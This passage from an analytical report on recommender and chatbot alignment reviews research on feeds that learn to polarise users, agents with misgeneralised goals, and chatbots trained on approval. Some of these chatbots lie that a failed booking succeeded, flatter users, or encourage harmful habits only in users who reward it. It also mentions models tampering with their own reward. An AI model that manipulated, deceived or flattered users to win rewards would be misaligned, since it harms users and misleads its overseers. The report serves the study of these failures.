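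They define several terms for such cases. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and absent otherwise. A present incentive is revealed to a learner that, given unlimited capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than chance, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner pursues an incentive if it actually acts on it. It may fail to do so even when the incentive is revealed, for instance because it has too little data. In these terms, Russell says that the incentive to change users is present and that today's feeds pursue it.

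The first test is a guessing game. In each round, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the total squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number but removes the loss of 1 on the other, so the average total falls to about 1.25. The program therefore has an incentive to predict above 0.5, even though each such prediction increases its expected loss in the current round.

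In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The designers instruct it to consider only the current round, so it should always defect.

Programs trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The metric stayed the same, but the programs now often failed, especially in large populations with frequent selection. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 has an easier next round, and if selection happens then, that copy scores well and is more likely to be duplicated. Selection can therefore reward a copy for the effects of its earlier choices, even though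 the step-by-step learning responds only to the current error.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner through separate copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefits from any changes it makes to a copy. In both tests this reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with only ten learners and selection after every round, agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

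### A simulated feed that narrows its users

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system puts an article at the top for one type of user, that type's interest in the topic grows. That type also becomes more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the article interested it. The simulation can show whether the training method affects how much drift in users a recommender produces, but it cannot show that feeds change people, because the drift is there "by construction", as they emphasise.

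Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type remained. When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the population-trained ones still caused more drift once accuracy exceeded 60%, so better accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Below that level they caused less drift, perhaps because only strong recommenders can exploit the incentive to change users.

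Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning under ordinary training and made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge. Once one copy is full of sports fans and another is full of people obsessed with politics, a learner that moves between them faces a different task each time.

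The simulation also separates preference shifts from changes in who uses the platform. A platform's average user may become more extreme because the feed changed people's minds, which is a preference shift, or because it bored moderate users until they left. These changes look alike from outside, and both make clicks easier to predict.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

These recommenders were not meant to plan, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated some that do, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained them with reinforcement learning (RL), which teaches a system to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, and compared this with myopic training, which rewards only the response to the next recommendation.

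The simulated users' tastes are points on a circle, and nearly everyone starts near 130 degrees. Over time, their tastes move towards the content they expect to see. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from anyone whose tastes move there.

Engagement is high when a user is satisfied, even if the recommender has completely replaced that user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore add two scores. The first measures how well the chosen items suit the user's initial tastes, and the second measures how well they suit the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, a stand-in for natural change. The "penalised" systems in the table were trained to maximise the sum of all three scores.

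| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial tastes | Fit with "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

RL produced 31% more engagement than myopic training by shifting people's tastes to ones their former selves would not have shared. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. So a system with no incentive to change its users may change them anyway, and making it myopic protects them only partly.

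Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but the penalised RL system has 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, and less even than the plain myopic system. A company would also have to infer users' tastes from behaviour, since it cannot observe them. When Carroll and colleagues did this with their simulated users, the estimates ranked the RL systems correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's sum, putting it at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

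*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives an easier-to-follow example of the manipulation. Its system shows five simulated users 30 posts each, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever partisan users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to 75%. This rule is a crude version of a real finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

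The system learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session it tested the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed the newly polarised user what they now wanted. If seven right-wing posts take the strong-left user from 40% to the 75% limit, the system loses 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 expected clicks on those posts and gains 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 over the last 15. The system used the same strategy on partisans it had not encountered in training. It left the centrist alone because the simulation offered no way to gain clicks by changing them.

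A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then used only the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing manipulation even though a simpler strategy did about as well. It could equally be reassuring, since a firm that banned manipulation would lose little. However, about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarises partisans a little.

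Both simulations contain users whom a recommender can change in ways that raise its reward, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their set-up so that RL would lead to manipulation. The simulations show only that manipulation can be the best strategy if users can be changed in this way and training credits a recommendation with what happens later.

### Which real systems look beyond the next click

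The ranking model that X has published predicts how someone will react to a single post. That task does not reward the model for changing the person's tastes over time. Other companies have gone beyond predicting reactions to single posts.

Facebook already used RL for some push notifications in 2018. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that the company had previously scored notifications with a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much like the sum that ranks a feed, and that this missed effects appearing long after the decision to send. The new system estimates the long-run value of sending a notification and of dropping it, and sends it if sending is better by a large enough margin. It receives rewards for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification. The paper reports a significant improvement in activity but gives no percentage.

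In Gauci and colleagues' account, before using RL, a team tests whether any recorded feature both responds to the system's actions and helps predict reward. Without such a feature, planning ahead has no benefit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point about the same platform that RL adds nothing to an ordinary predictive score where nothing helps predict the next state. So a long-horizon recommender is useful only when it can influence something that affects later reward. This may be something harmless, such as how tired a user is of notifications, or it may be an opinion. Gauci and colleagues mention features of the person and of the notification but don't list them, so outsiders cannot tell which. The system can only send or drop a notification, so it probably has limited power over anyone's politics.

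More recent systems choose the content itself. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that a video platform tested an RL recommender, which plans within a single session, against a greedy one-step recommender on 40 million users. With the RL recommender, people watched 8.85% more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has tried a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system trained on the long-term value of each viewer's relationship with a creator. The system raised revenue by 38.64% on the company's live-streaming feed, but raised weekly retention by only 0.021% on the short-video feed. The paper equates this retention gain with millions of additional active users, which is hard to believe. Kuaishou has a little over 400 million daily users,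 according to *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on its video search, and 0.021% of 400 million is 84,000.

A system can also look ahead without RL. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Pinterest team tried to optimise for whether people come back. Returns are rare, slow and hard to trace to any one recommendation, so the team looked for early signs of them. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% of whom then became active on three or more days in each of the next two. Saving posts and following long chains of related posts, which the company calls a "rabbit hole", predicted this change, but lightly browsing many topics did not once the team allowed for how much people had seen.

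Pinterest's ranking models now credit a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, giving less credit the later they occur. The method works with ordinary supervised learning, and Pinterest uses it in its home feed, search and notifications. A feed's horizon therefore depends on which outcomes its training labels include, as well as on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

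A company's testing process may lengthen the horizon further. Keeping the versions that do best in short experiments resembles the selection step in population-based training, because a version that made its test group easier to engage in the first week would get more engagement in the second. Nobody has shown that this happens. Preventing it through context swapping would mean moving users between versions every day, and the company could then no longer measure slow effects like the one in Facebook's notifications experiment.

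### Would training find the strategy?

Even if a sufficiently capable system would learn to manipulate its users, current feeds may not. Making people more predictable is difficult, and any gain might be too small to distinguish from noise, or trivial next to the gain from showing people what they already like. Some apparent cases of manipulation may not involve a change in preferences. For example, a viewer who discovers a new channel will click on its next videos more predictably, but may only have learned that the channel exists.

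Noise is a weaker objection on a large platform, which has enough users to detect small effects. Suppose one post raises a user's expected clicks over the next 100 posts from 5 to 5.1. This change couldn't be detected in one person, but if clicks are independent, an experiment with about 7,600 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Real users' clicks vary more than this assumes, so the experiment would need more people. Learning such effects for every combination of user and post is harder.

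A more serious objection is that extreme political content also gets clicks straight away, so training might favour it even if it did not make people's views more predictable. One participant in a forum discussion titled *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* guesses that training would select the same model either way. The feed might then radicalise people, but only as a side effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison in their definitions. They call user tampering "learnable" when changing the user would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" it only if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. By that standard, if the suspicion about extreme content is correct, real feeds harm people without exploiting user tampering.

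Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised broader doubts in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. He was not convinced either way about whether recommender systems are a major problem. The essay supported its list of harms with two news articles, a study that seemed to Shah to be about users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper about phones and cognitive capacity. It now includes a note acknowledging that the evidence for these harms is weak and speculative.

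Shah also thinks that most RL systems are better understood as repeating what worked in the past than as devising new plans, though some of the very largest, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, may be exceptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender can also be described as repeating what worked, yet it polarised its users. A system can learn such a strategy without planning if the sequence of steps that leads to more clicks occurs often enough in its experience and training credits the early steps with the later clicks.

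But Shah's point does limit what we can learn from the simulation. The simulated recommender chose among three sources, whereas a real one chooses among thousands of posts at every step and is much less likely to find a high-reward sequence by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans also deliberately used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best possible strategy. The deep-learning version that companies use has no such guarantee. Their result is therefore better evidence of what the best strategy is than of whether a real feed would find it.

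### What happens to real people's attitudes

The industrial trials above measured engagement, revenue and retention, not opinions. The evidence on opinions comes from academic experiments, and it is mixed.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in polarisation among Facebook and Instagram users after three months in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment. If the ranking had been keeping people polarised from day to day, removing it should have had some effect.

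Two later experiments on X did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile partisan and antidemocratic content 1,256 people saw over ten days of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when people saw less of this content, and cooled by about as much when they saw more. This is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect people, but the researchers chose which posts to move, so it does not show what X's own ranking was trained to do.

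In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side did not change significantly. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change in views. The researchers suggest that the algorithm had led these people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. This could also help explain the null result at Facebook, where the participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment began.

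So feeds can modestly change what people think, though not on every measure. In the X experiment, attitudes and engagement moved together, but that doesn't show that the change in attitudes produced the engagement. The algorithm may have raised engagement by choosing more gripping posts, and shifted opinions because many of those posts were conservative. None of these experiments tests whether training selected the ranking for its effect on users. The trial in *RecoMind* came closer in one respect, since it compared a planning system with a greedy one. If the platform had also surveyed some of those 40 million users about their tastes or politics, it could have learned whether the planning system changes people more than the greedy one does.

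### Faithful to the metric

If a feed did learn to polarise people because polarised people click more, it would still be doing what the company asked, which was to get clicks. The learned goal would match the metric, although the behaviour is easily mistaken for a system departing from its instructions.

If the company did not want clicks obtained this way, the problem is outer misalignment. Krueger and colleagues call it a "specification problem", a discrepancy between the performance measure and what the designers intended. If the company learns what is happening and welcomes the revenue, it is a misaligned principal. A company could even reward the model directly for changing its users. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with incentives meant to encourage manipulation, including one to polarise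 users and one to depolarise them. He does not claim that anyone is doing this now, or that current methods would allow it.

Krueger and colleagues' own experiments complicate the label, because the behaviour changed with the training method even though the metric stayed the same. If the metric alone specified the task, changing the training method would at most make the system better or worse at it. The researchers conclude that a metric specifies only the ends, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the acceptable means. An engineer who adds population-based training to speed up learning may therefore be changing the task without realising it.

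The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can confuse a diagnosis. The agent's cooperation looks like inner misalignment, because the designers told it to maximise its reward in the current round and cooperating loses it half a point every time. But the selection step kept the agents with the highest current scores, and an agent that had cooperated in the previous round had a higher current score, so the training process as a whole rewarded cooperation. The failure still counts as outer misalignment if "metric" includes everything that training selects for and the period over which it selects.

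One of their results does not fit even this broader definition. They also trained agents by Q-learning, a standard RL method, without a population and set to ignore future rewards. From specially chosen starting conditions, 10 of 30 agents ended up mostly cooperating, though nothing in the training rewarded them for it. These agents usually repeated their last move, so they tended to cooperate in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds give higher rewards. The agents therefore credited their current move with a reward that the previous one had produced.

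This is a mistake about cause and effect, not a result of correctly optimizing a bad metric. The same mistake could occur in a feed. Keen Pinterest users may save more posts and also return sooner, and a ranking model that learns from that pattern could mistake the effects of their existing enthusiasm for effects of its recommendations.

The diagnosis would be different again if a model kept pushing people towards extremes after this had stopped bringing in clicks. The metric could not explain that behaviour, so the question would be what the model had learned to pursue instead.

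## When the trained model pursues something other than its metric

A model that kept pushing people towards extremes after this stopped bringing in clicks would be an example of inner misalignment. It would have learned a goal that scored well in training, such as finding whatever makes a user angry, and would keep pursuing that goal competently where the metric no longer rewarded it.

Two ordinary failures can look like a model pursuing something other than its metric. The model may forecast badly for an unfamiliar group of users, which is just a prediction error. Or it may raise the metric in a way nobody wanted, as simulated recommenders did when they polarised people to get more clicks later, but it is then still pursuing the metric.

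The maze with the red doors helps to distinguish these failures. If the program bumps into walls once the doors are blue, it can't navigate. If it walks through the nearest door a thousand times, it has exploited a reward for reaching doors. It has the wrong goal only if it walks efficiently past the blue doors to some other red object. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program pseudo-aligned, because its goal agrees with the metric on past training data but not on everything it may meet later. Its training scores would not reveal the problem, and because the metric shapes a model only during training, nothing would correct the program's goal after that.

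### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They define it as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

One of their experiments used CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put coins in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the right-hand end, but usually without the coin.

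The agent had apparently learned to run right. But running to the wall would have earned the same points in training, and the researchers needed further tests before favouring either explanation. The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed coins less often than it would have if they had been invisible. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

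According to Langosco and colleagues, this kind of failure requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, so they are not enough to predict a failure. Whether one occurs also depends largely on which goal is easier to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, adds that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. A feed that cannot predict which calm posts would interest a new group of users is therefore not an example of this failure, even if it shows them many angry posts.

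Langosco and colleagues also give a statistical version of their definition. It compares two explanations of what a system did in new conditions. Either it was acting to raise some reward, which makes it an "agent", or it was following a fixed rule with no goal, which makes it a "device". Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the system earns little of the real reward and

p(behaviour | agent) > p(behaviour | device)

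Each side averages over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible each one seemed beforehand.

Suppose a feed's model has to choose between a calm post and an angry one ten times, on a topic absent from its training data. Users now prefer the calm posts, but the model picks the angry one nine times. If a model that seeks out anger would pick the angry post 90% of the time, the probability of this particular sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Under a fixed rule that doesn't cover the new topic and picks at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The sequence is therefore about 40 times as likely under the agent explanation. But another fixed rule, "furious headlines hold people longest", would also have picked the angry posts. If we thought that rule plausible beforehand, we could not use this test to distinguish a goal from an outdated belief.

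### Why an ordinary ranking model is a weak candidate

In an ordinary feed, the network only predicts what users will do. The company sets the objective outside the network by choosing how much weight each prediction gets, and a separate sorting step applies those weights.

On a feed built this way, version three of the earlier example is almost certainly a forecasting error. In that version, a calm feed would hold people for 40 minutes a day and an angry one holds them for 30, but the system serves the angry one anyway. If the network forecast both figures correctly, the sorting step would put the calm posts on top. The angry posts can rank higher only if the forecasts are too high for them or too low for the calm ones. Anyone with the logs can check this by comparing the forecasts with what users did.

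In principle, the network could have learned to run a search of its own and be distorting its forecasts to get angry posts shown. But its training rewards accuracy, so the distortion would lower its score unless it was confined to material too rare to affect the score much. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the conditions under which training produces an internal search are very poorly understood. We therefore can't rule out this possibility, though none of the studies of feeds described so far found such a search.

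Networks learn shortcuts. For example, a ranking model might treat capital letters as a sign that people will reply. Langosco and colleagues note that such shortcuts resemble goal misgeneralisation, but they think it is hard to separate failures of skill from failures of goal in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* covers every kind of learning, so it does not exclude a ranking model. But calling the shortcut a goal adds little if it can be fixed like any other bad forecast, with newer or more varied data.

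Retraining updates the model's estimates with newer data. Suppose people used to spend 50 minutes on the angry feed, but their tastes change overnight and they now spend 30. The company retrains its model every day on the last 30 days of logs. If the model's estimate is roughly the average over that period, it falls by two-thirds of a minute a day and drops below the calm feed's 40 minutes after 15 days. Without retraining, the model would overrate angry posts indefinitely.

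Retraining corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. A feed collects plenty of data on the posts it shows and very little on the posts it doesn't, so retraining soon corrects an inflated estimate for angry posts but may never correct a low one for calm posts. An outside observer could mistake this gap in the data for a persistent preference for anger.

### What would make a recommender a stronger candidate

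The case for inner misalignment would be stronger if the network itself chose what to show and learned from rewards that arrive much later. Some of the systems described earlier already work this way, including Facebook's for notifications and Kuaishou's for matching viewers with creators. A return visit next month is a rare and delayed signal, and Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn substitute goals that are simpler or are met more often.

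Another of their games shows how a useful step can turn into a goal. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which gained it nothing and delayed its reward. Similarly, if people who commented during the training period usually returned, a recommender trained to bring people back might learn to provoke comments and keep doing so after commenters were no longer more likely to return.

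A company might struggle to notice this. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that chose its moves and the part that estimated how well it was doing had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected only the estimates would have misunderstood the moves. Ordinary improvements might not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by forecasting the outcomes of its actions and separately estimating how rewarding each outcome is. If the reward estimates are biased, better forecasts can make things worse, because the system then pursues the wrong outcomes more effectively.

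Rare retraining would also let a substitute goal do more harm. A company that retrains a small ranking model every night gives it little time to act on an outdated goal. If the company instead fine-tuned a large model twice a year and used it in countries or on topics that its training had barely covered, a substitute goal could do damage for months.

Language models that choose or write the content meet more of these conditions than ranking models do. They have broad skills from earlier training, so they are less likely to become merely incompetent when circumstances change. The same network also selects and composes the output, with no separate formula to override it. The closest evidence therefore comes from experiments on language models, not feeds. It should be judged by whether the behaviour continues after the reward that produced it is removed, but no one tested this directly.

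### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly updated it on ratings of its latest conversations. A language model generated the users' ratings, in most settings Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself.

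In one setting, people described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. In the first experiments, all of them gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

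The experimenters then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The chatbot learned to identify these users from cues in their background. It encouraged their habits and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background did not describe gameable users as gullible.

This behaviour is evidence against a misgeneralised goal. A model that had learned "encourage whatever the user is tempted by" would have encouraged the other 98% as well. This one mostly encouraged users only when this was rewarded, as we would expect from a model that was pursuing approval accurately. It is a case of outer misalignment, assuming the developer wanted a helpful chatbot and used approval as a stand-in.

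Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations so that the chatbot would not learn from them. In the booking task this stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. This still won approval and the veto didn't catch it, so this too is outer misalignment.

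In the therapy task and a task where users asked political questions, the veto removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful. It had learned only from borderline conversations that the vetoing model considered harmless. Of all these experiments, these two come closest to showing inner misalignment, because the chatbot's behaviour was more harmful than anything the training had rewarded. The chatbot may have learned to endorse whatever the user wants, a goal that fits the borderline examples but would also lead it to endorse much worse things.

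The result doesn't settle whether the chatbot learned a goal, though. In most versions of the experiment, the vetoed conversations were dropped from the training data, so the chatbot was neither rewarded nor penalized for them. Training on many slightly indulgent answers might also make a model more indulgent in general without giving it a goal. One version is more informative because it trained the chatbot against the vetoed conversations, but no version clearly did better than the others. The experimenters could have gone further by taking a chatbot that had learned to indulge people, reversing the ratings and counting how many rounds of training it took to stop.

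When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect the process that produces the answer, so it does not settle what the model is pursuing. Their work also provides little evidence about long horizons. They tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful than those trained over one or two.

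Something similar happened with a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Some testers thought the model was slightly "off". But the company launched it because users in comparison tests rated it well, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

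By OpenAI's own account, this was outer misalignment, because it had put too much weight on a signal that rewarded flattery and the model learned to flatter users. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to one in which they chose approval over honesty, but OpenAI's withdrawal of the update within days fits it reasonably well. The episode doesn't show whether the flattery would have continued once the reward changed, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version instead of retraining the flattering one with better rewards. Its later models don't show this either, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to both the training and the standing instructions that the model receives, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

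### Posts written to win readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a setting closer to a social media feed. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write posts about news articles, sales pitches for products and statements for political candidates. For each article, product or candidate, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities said which they preferred and why. With the more successful of two training methods, the model learned to reproduce the version most of them preferred and to predict their comments.

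GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
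| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |

The abstract reports the first Qwen result as a 188.6% rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the original. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of their contests, but they contained less disinformation than before, so gaining popularity did not require making things up.

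The simulated readers saw the posts but not the articles, so they could not reward accuracy. In one example, the article gave a death toll of at least 78 and the trained model wrote 80. Readers may well have preferred posts with concrete figures, though they are unlikely to have preferred the higher toll itself. A model that learns to supply figures will get some of them wrong.

El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. If we take that instruction as the intended goal, this is outer misalignment, but an influencer who cares only about engagement would have got what they wanted. Either way, the experiment cannot show that the behaviour outlasts the reward, because El and Zou tested the models on new articles but never changed what the readers liked. They checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests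 that the gain in persuasiveness was real, but it is not evidence about the model's goals.

### Do bad habits spread?

If a model learned to exploit one reward and then behaved badly in unrelated tasks, it would be harder to blame the metric. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits consistently carried over between variations of the same task, and often from one of their four kinds of task to another. But this doesn't settle whether the metric is to blame, because all of those tasks involved a user the chatbot could please, and the habits might have earned approval in the new task too.

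More distant effects were hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original model, and when only 2% of users were gameable the difference disappeared. The habits may not have spread that far, or general tests may rarely include the cues that trigger them, which is the explanation Williams and colleagues favour. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful advice to gameable users in place, so a good score is weak evidence that the habits haven't spread.

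Other research points the same way but doesn't settle the question. Williams and colleagues cite Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who found that models trained on deliberately faulty rewards went on to exploit rewards in other tasks. They also cite Denison and colleagues, who found that models could progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward, but only very rarely and after a carefully designed sequence of tasks. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues, whose models became harmful or deceptive in general after training on narrow sets of unsafe examples. This is the most dramatic kind of spread, but those models learned from bad examples, whereas an engagement-trained system would have found a way to exploit a reward.

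### Is the distinction sound?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to divide the alignment problem into outer and inner parts. Alex Turner argues this in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He says the division assumes that designers will write down an objective that captures what they want and then make the model care about only that objective. He thinks that either step may be harder than aligning the system in some other way, and that neither is necessary. In his view, training rewards shape a network as a chisel shapes a statue, so they don't have to match the goal that designers want the model to learn.

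The argument applies well to feeds. A model whose only goal was engagement would look for every way to raise it, including the manipulation that worries Russell. A model that had learned a more modest goal, such as showing people what their friends posted, would be misaligned with the metric but might be much better for its users. So when the metric is flawed, a gap between it and the learned goal (a failure of inner alignment) is not always a fault.

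In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo keeps the distinction but shows how hard it is to define. His simplest version classifies a model's undesirable but competent behaviour in new conditions by how it would score on the original reward. A high score means the reward was wrong, and a low score means the model learned the wrong goal. He calls behaviour inner misalignment only if it is also undesirable, so a harmless habit does not count.

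This test works while the new conditions resemble the old ones. When they differ a lot, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That is a misgeneralised goal if the designers wanted lines but a success if they wanted yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both aims.

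Ngo instead classifies failures by their cause. A failure is outer if correcting a few training rewards would have prevented the behaviour, and inner if the model was so strongly inclined to generalise that way that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. CoinRun shows that this distinction can be hard to apply. The researchers fixed most of the problem by moving the coin in a small share of levels. This left the coin's value unchanged but changed which behaviour earned points, so one could describe the fix as either better rewards or more varied experience.

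For models that keep learning after release, Ngo also considers how quickly their goals respond to new feedback. He leans towards calling a failure outer if better rewards could have corrected it quickly, and he accepts that there is no sharp boundary between ten updates and 100,000. This applies to feeds because they keep learning. A habit of promoting angry posts that disappears after 15 days of retraining differs only in degree from one that survives a year of it.

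One defence of the split is that it was never meant to classify every failure. Turner quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who does not think one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which part is inner. Christiano uses the terms mainly for a two-step strategy, in which designers find a good objective and then build a system that has adopted it. Turner also considers the objection that some objectives are easier to exploit than others, so it is worth looking for better ones. He agrees that, other things being equal, designers should reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour, but he does not think they should hope to find a reward that no amount of optimisation could exploit.

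He also concedes that in chess it is fine to reward winning and leave the rest to training, because a program can check exactly who has won. An engagement metric is closer to chess than to human values in this respect. Minutes watched and weighted clicks are calculated by a formula, which still gives a result when tastes change or a new group of users arrives. So even in unfamiliar conditions, there is usually a definite answer to whether a feed's behaviour raises or lowers its metric.

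Christopher Leong's essay *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* helps explain why the outer label causes more trouble. Leong says the terms originally concerned artificial general intelligence, for which the reward would have to capture all human values. When a system has a narrow task, people feel that the reward need only cover that task. A reward for accurately predicting clicks meets this narrower standard but falls far short of the original one. This report avoids the ambiguity by measuring the metric against the firm's aim, but that aim can be vague or disputed, as Facebook's was after 2018.

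For feeds, then, the inner half of the classification is better founded than the outer half, even though there is less evidence of cases that belong in it. The inner half is less well founded for chatbots trained on approval. Williams and colleagues could have asked their simulated users to rate any answer, but a company cannot know how millions of real people would have rated conversations that never took place.

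## When the firm gets what it wants at users' expense

Under the third diagnosis, the model raises the metric, the metric serves the firm's aim, and users would still be better off with a different feed. Version two of the earlier example fits this diagnosis, because the angry feed earned the company more than the calm one its users preferred.

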